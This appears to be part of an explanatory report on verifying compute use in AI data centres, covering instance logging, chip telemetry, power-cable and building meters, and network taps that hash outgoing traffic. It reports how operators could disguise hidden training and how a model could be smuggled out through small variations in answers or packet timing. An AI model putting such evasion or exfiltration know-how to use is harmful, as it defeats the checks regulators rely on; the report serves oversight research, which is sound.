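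A developer falsifies its report when it misstates a fact, for instance by recording work on the teacher model as a safety test. This would be hard to spot in a single total, so Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports that explain every estimate and exemption. A regulator that disagreed with an exemption could then recalculate the total, and an auditor could check whether the safety test had taken place.

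### Counting digital minds

Suppose a law limited the number of digital minds (programs that might have experiences of their own) that a facility could run at once. A record of total compute would not be enough to show compliance because, as Heim and colleagues point out, the compute used to run a model depends on both the number of copies and their speed.

The 10,000 chips in the earlier example perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 40% utilisation. If one mind needed 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second to run at normal speed, the facility could run 1,000 minds at that speed, 100 at ten times that speed, or 10,000 at a tenth of it.

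The operator would therefore have to record which model each instance used, when it started and stopped, and how fast it ran. A six-month total would not show whether the number of running instances briefly exceeded the cap. The law would also have to define an instance, because one copy of a model on a group of chips can hold many conversations at once, and each might or might not count as a separate mind.

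Numbered and signed entries could protect this log as they do a cash register's, but they would not reveal an instance that the operator never logged. Comparing the log with total compute would help reveal such omissions. If the logged instances accounted for only 60% of the compute used, the operator would have to explain the other 40%. Even a small discrepancy could matter, because minds running very slowly would use little compute.

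## Meters proposed for compute facilities and how they have tested

Most checks on an operator's compute figures are indirect. An electricity bill or a cloud invoice can show that a figure is implausible, but neither records what the chips did. Researchers have therefore proposed meters that would record the chips' work as it happens, and have begun to test them. The proposals differ mainly in who controls the meter.

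| Meter | Where it sits | Who controls it | Testing by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip readings | Inside the AI chip | The operator's software today, protected hardware in future designs | Experiments on nine models of chip, with honest readings |
| Electrical sensors | On a chip's power cable or the building's supply | The verifier | Single chips in a laboratory, whole facilities in simulation |
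| Network taps | On the cables between the data centre and the outside world | The operator and the verifier, each checking the other | A design and a software simulation |

Baker and colleagues treat the three as largely independent layers, so a flaw in one would not necessarily undermine the others. In July 2025, they expected that operators could get around all three until researchers made substantial progress.

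### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's AI chips measure their own power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and how busy they are. Software can read these counters without noticeably slowing the chip, whereas more detailed profiling can make a job take 13 times as long or longer. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They used the recordings to build a program that labels each half-minute of a chip's activity as training or not, and it was right 98.2% of the time.

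Training stands out from inference partly because it takes more energy. During inference, the chip only runs the model forwards to produce an answer. During training, it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a passage therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it. An operator can spread the extra energy use over a longer time but cannot avoid it.

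Rahman and Tajdari also tried 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference. After learning from examples of a disguise, the program detected every run that used it. For the hardest test, they designed disguises with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the program worked. The improved program caught 43% to 87% of these cases when its examples did not include the disguise. A regulator would therefore have to keep the program secret, or operators could design around it as Volkswagen did with the published emissions test. Training spread over several chips was much easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, which is encouraging because the largest training runs use thousands of chips.

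The program also labelled about 3% of other work as training. A day has 2,880 half-minutes, so at that rate a chip doing only permitted work would cause about 88 false alarms a day. A regulator would therefore have to look for signs of training that persist across many chips.

### What a signature would add

All these results depend on true readings. If a cloud provider is checking a customer, the readings are fairly trustworthy, because the customer does not control the software that collects them. If a regulator is checking the company that runs the data centre, that company's software collects and passes on the readings, so they are self-reported even if a sensor in the chip produced the originals. Gargiulo and Kulp point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that the software could make up readings or replay old ones from a permitted job.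 A better detection program would not help, because the data it received would look like a permitted job's.

A signed reading would make such changes detectable. The verifier would send a new random number, as in the identity check for exported chips, but the chip would sign it together with a reading, such as 40% utilisation. If the operator changes 40% to 12%, the signature no longer matches. If the operator sends last month's reading instead, it contains the wrong random number.

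The signature protects the reading only from the moment of signing, as with sales in a cash register. If the operator's software can change the number after it leaves the counter and before it is signed, the chip will put a valid signature on a false reading. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want a protected path from the counter, signed messages that nobody can reuse, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved one. Even with these protections, the readings would not cover undeclared chips.

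Parts of such a system already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip can give a signed report on its own state, and cloud providers use this attestation to protect each customer's data from other customers. The H100 also counts arithmetic operations, as a compute threshold requires. But according to Ansari's April 2026 survey, these counters exist for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. Ansari also found that protected computing on AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once, whereas frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

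### Proposed secure hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations and sign the totals. If anyone interfered with the enclosure, a detection system would erase the signing key. The guarantee processor could then no longer produce valid reports, and the missing reports would reveal the interference.

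Another design in Ansari's survey spreads thousands of small security circuits across the AI chip. Each circuit keeps a usage allowance and stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's silicon. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but no single enclosure would protect them.

Neither design is close to use. Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it. Getting enough of the new chips into data centres would take another four years. If the firms had started in April 2026, the meters would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

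Inspectors from one country may also not trust a chip designed by another country's company. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges, and warn that operators may have to replace insecure chips. Researchers have repeatedly breached SGX, the system in Intel chips that shields software from the computer's owner. Ansari therefore argues that regulators should aim for tamper-evident hardware, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than unbreakable hardware.

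The simple counters intrude very little because they contain no text, code or model parameters. A guarantee processor could access all the data passing through it, so the operator would have to trust it to release only the agreed totals. Some versions could also stop a chip that broke a rule. Ansari expects many governments to reject any system that would let another country switch off their chips. The enclosure's designers partly address this concern by separating the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

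### Sensors on the power cable

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the electricity a chip uses. Gargiulo and Kulp put a clamp around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. The clamp senses the cable's magnetic field, which changes with the current, and they recorded the field ten million times a second. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power while the chip updated the model's parameters.

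They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. For three of them, the program caught at least 99% of the training without having learned from examples of that disguise. For the hardest to detect, it caught 48% to 88%. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published programs on new recordings from the same type of chip. One program misclassified every prompt-processing sample as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The new recordings differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's in several ways, including the AI models and the recording equipment, but a regulator's recordings would also differ from the laboratory's.

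### Comparing the current with the declaration

Kimpson's own method tests whether a chip is doing its declared work, rather than whether it is training. The verifier first records the current during each kind of declared work, and a program learns the normal pattern from these reference recordings. The program then flags any five-second window that looks different. It needs no examples of forbidden work, so the verifier does not have to guess how an operator might disguise it.

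Kimpson tested the method on 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 chip running a small language model. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds.

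The program raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time, including when the alarm came. Because the test included so little inference, Kimpson calculates that the true rate of false alarms during inference could be as high as six an hour. Even at one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a facility with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to decide which ones to investigate.

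An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared calculations that had nothing to do with AI, the program's alarm was on almost all the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to ask questions but does not prove a violation.

#### The reference recording

The weakest point is the reference recording. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, they will soon notice, because the program will normally raise an alarm whenever the chip does that work. When Kimpson left out the stage in which the model reads a prompt, the program flagged every window of that stage. But if the operator corrupts the recording with undeclared work, the program may treat hidden training as normal, and inspectors would see no more alarms than an honest operator would produce.

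Inspectors can test the program by giving it a known training job and seeing whether it raises an alarm. This exposes only some of the silent failures, because a program with a corrupted reference may flag obvious training but miss a hidden run that looks more like the declared work. The test job therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as a hidden run would.

It is better to protect the reference recording from the start. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness it and spread it over several days. A short reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of inference of the same kind run on other days. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a template face a similar problem, because they must first establish that the template is genuine.

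Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted a disguise in response to the program, and used a language model far smaller than commercial ones. A company that serves many models to a changing mix of customers would have to declare much more, and the verifier would have to record all of it.

### Metering the whole building

Putting a clamp on every chip would be laborious, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. The method would also be fairly intrusive. The recordings contain no text or model files, but other researchers have used similar electrical and magnetic signals to reconstruct the structure and parameters of AI models. A verifier could reduce this risk by analysing the recordings on site and taking away only the alarms.

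A meter on the building's power supply would need less access and reveal less about each chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a simulation to test whether such a meter could still detect training. When many chips train one model, they compute together and then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm in the simulation because the mix of requests keeps changing.

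The rhythm of training drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers borrowed a method from sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes. With five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide. A fairly basic meter is enough, as long as it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

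The researchers allowed a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three a day at each facility. Of the eight disguises they tried, only a highly irregular training schedule hid many runs, and its strongest version concealed training in 73% of five-minute periods. If the verifier combined the results over a whole day, it would still catch 87% of those runs, while raising a false alarm on about one day in a thousand. In a small experiment on a real chip, a model trained with this disguise needed 93% more computation to perform as well as one trained normally.

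All the detection rates come from simulated power data, because companies treat measurements of real facilities as proprietary. At a real site, other regular loads, including the chips' own power management and large batches of inference, could cause false alarms. The method would also miss training in which the chips did not work in step. A large enough battery, possibly installed for innocent reasons, could smooth out the building's power demand, and the verifier would then need a meter between the battery and the chips.

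### How much work a power meter can miss

Power readings are better at showing what kind of work chips are doing than how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy an Nvidia A100 chip uses per arithmetic operation. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format, which sets how precisely the chip represents each number. Within one common format it still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some values take more energy to multiply than others.

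So 100 trillion declared operations might use 110 joules or 219 joules. A verifier who measures 219 joules cannot tell whether the declared work used all of it or only about half, with the rest going to something else. The researchers used such ranges to calculate the most work that could be hidden without the power reading revealing it, as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared format. The table applies their results to the earlier example of 10,000 chips over 90 days, but only as an illustration, because those chips are faster than an A100.

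| What the verifier knows or assumes, besides the power reading | Hidden work it cannot rule out | In the example (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% of capacity | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Also the energy the declared work should use, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Also that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a tested language model | 7.1% | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |
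| Also that the chips were never cold during the period | 5.9% | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |

The top figure exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast. This is a worst case and may be unreachable with any real schedule. But in an experiment, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. In the example, that would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times the EU threshold.

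Even the bottom row leaves room for hidden work of almost half the threshold, and its conditions are hard to meet. No verifier can yet reliably observe a chip's clock speed without trusting the operator, and re-running the declared work hardly helps if the speed is unknown. The energy figures also came from the chip's own counter. An outside meter would measure cooling and power losses as well, which would leave more room for hidden work.

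### Fingerprints of network traffic

A secretly trained model is much less useful if it cannot be copied out of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a network tap that would keep evidence of all data entering or leaving an AI cluster, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

The tap computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Once the verifier has the hash, the operator is committed to one version of the data without having revealed it.

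The check would work as follows:

1. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It sends a hash of each group to the verifier, who records the time.
2. The operator keeps the original data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the operator to account for them.
4. The operator sends the matching prompts, answers and settings to a secure replay facility, where the verifier cannot read them.
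5. The facility runs the declared model on the same prompts, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches the old one, the declared work accounts for that traffic.

Suppose each group contains 150 packets, and each packet carries one token of an answer. The data centre sends a 120-token answer about cooking, then a 70-token answer about football. The hash of the first 150 packets covers the whole cooking answer and the first 30 tokens of the football answer. To pass a challenge, the operator must supply both prompts, and the replay must reproduce all 150 packets exactly. If the packets had contained part of a secret model, running the declared model on ordinary prompts would not reproduce them.

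#### How many challenges are enough

The verifier can replay a random sample of the records instead of all of them, as in the proposed recall of exported chips. If 0.1% of the records are false, a verifier that issues 3,200 challenges has a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The number of challenges does not depend on the amount of traffic, so it would be the same at a much larger facility.

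Random challenges are much weaker against a single theft. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a facility with 100,000 chips would send at most 1,260 petabytes a year. A one-terabyte model would be less than a millionth of that. If every hash covers the same amount of data, 3,200 challenges would have about a 0.25% chance of hitting part of the model, and the verifier would need nearly four million for a 95% chance. They deliberately chose a high traffic estimate, but even if the true figure were a hundred times lower, 3,200 challenges would have only a 22% chance of hitting part of the model.

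#### Trust, privacy and cost

Neither side has to trust the other's equipment, because optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals leaving the other's devices. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. The tap also overwrites parts of each packet that the operator could otherwise choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed timetable, so that the operator can't hide a message in the packet labels or timing.

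Hashes reveal little as long as each covers enough data. If a hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this. The replay facility is a greater privacy concern because it needs customers' prompts and the operator's model in full.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The hard drives needed to store a year of traffic from 100,000 chips would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The replay facility would cost extra.

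#### What the tap cannot see

The tap cannot detect work whose results stay inside the building. It also fails if the operator has another way to send data out, such as a hidden radio link, so inspectors would have to monitor the site as well.

The largest gap is in the AI's answers. Running the same prompt twice can give slightly different results, and if the replay facility tolerates small differences, those differences could carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, someone could extract a one-terabyte model from a facility with 200,000 chips this way in under three days. The remedy is to make every replay match the original exactly. In April 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published software that makes its model's calculations exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

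The design is for data centres that mainly answer customers' requests, so a declared training run would need a different kind of replay. Ansari describes one in which the operator saves copies of the model during training and the verifier reruns selected stretches of the training between those copies. Ansari rates this method as needing more research too.

In June 2026 the tap was still only a design. A software simulation of it handled 39 megabits a second, while a facility with 100,000 chips would need about 320,000 megabits a second. Dedicated hardware is far faster than the simulation, and similar components already work in demanding settings. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of network taps to record exactly when trades happen.

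A replay facility could also make power meters more useful. While re-running the declared work, it could measure how much energy that work should have used, which is the condition in the second row of the power table. The facility's chips would have to match the operator's closely, and the verifier would still need a reliable way to learn the operator's clock speed.
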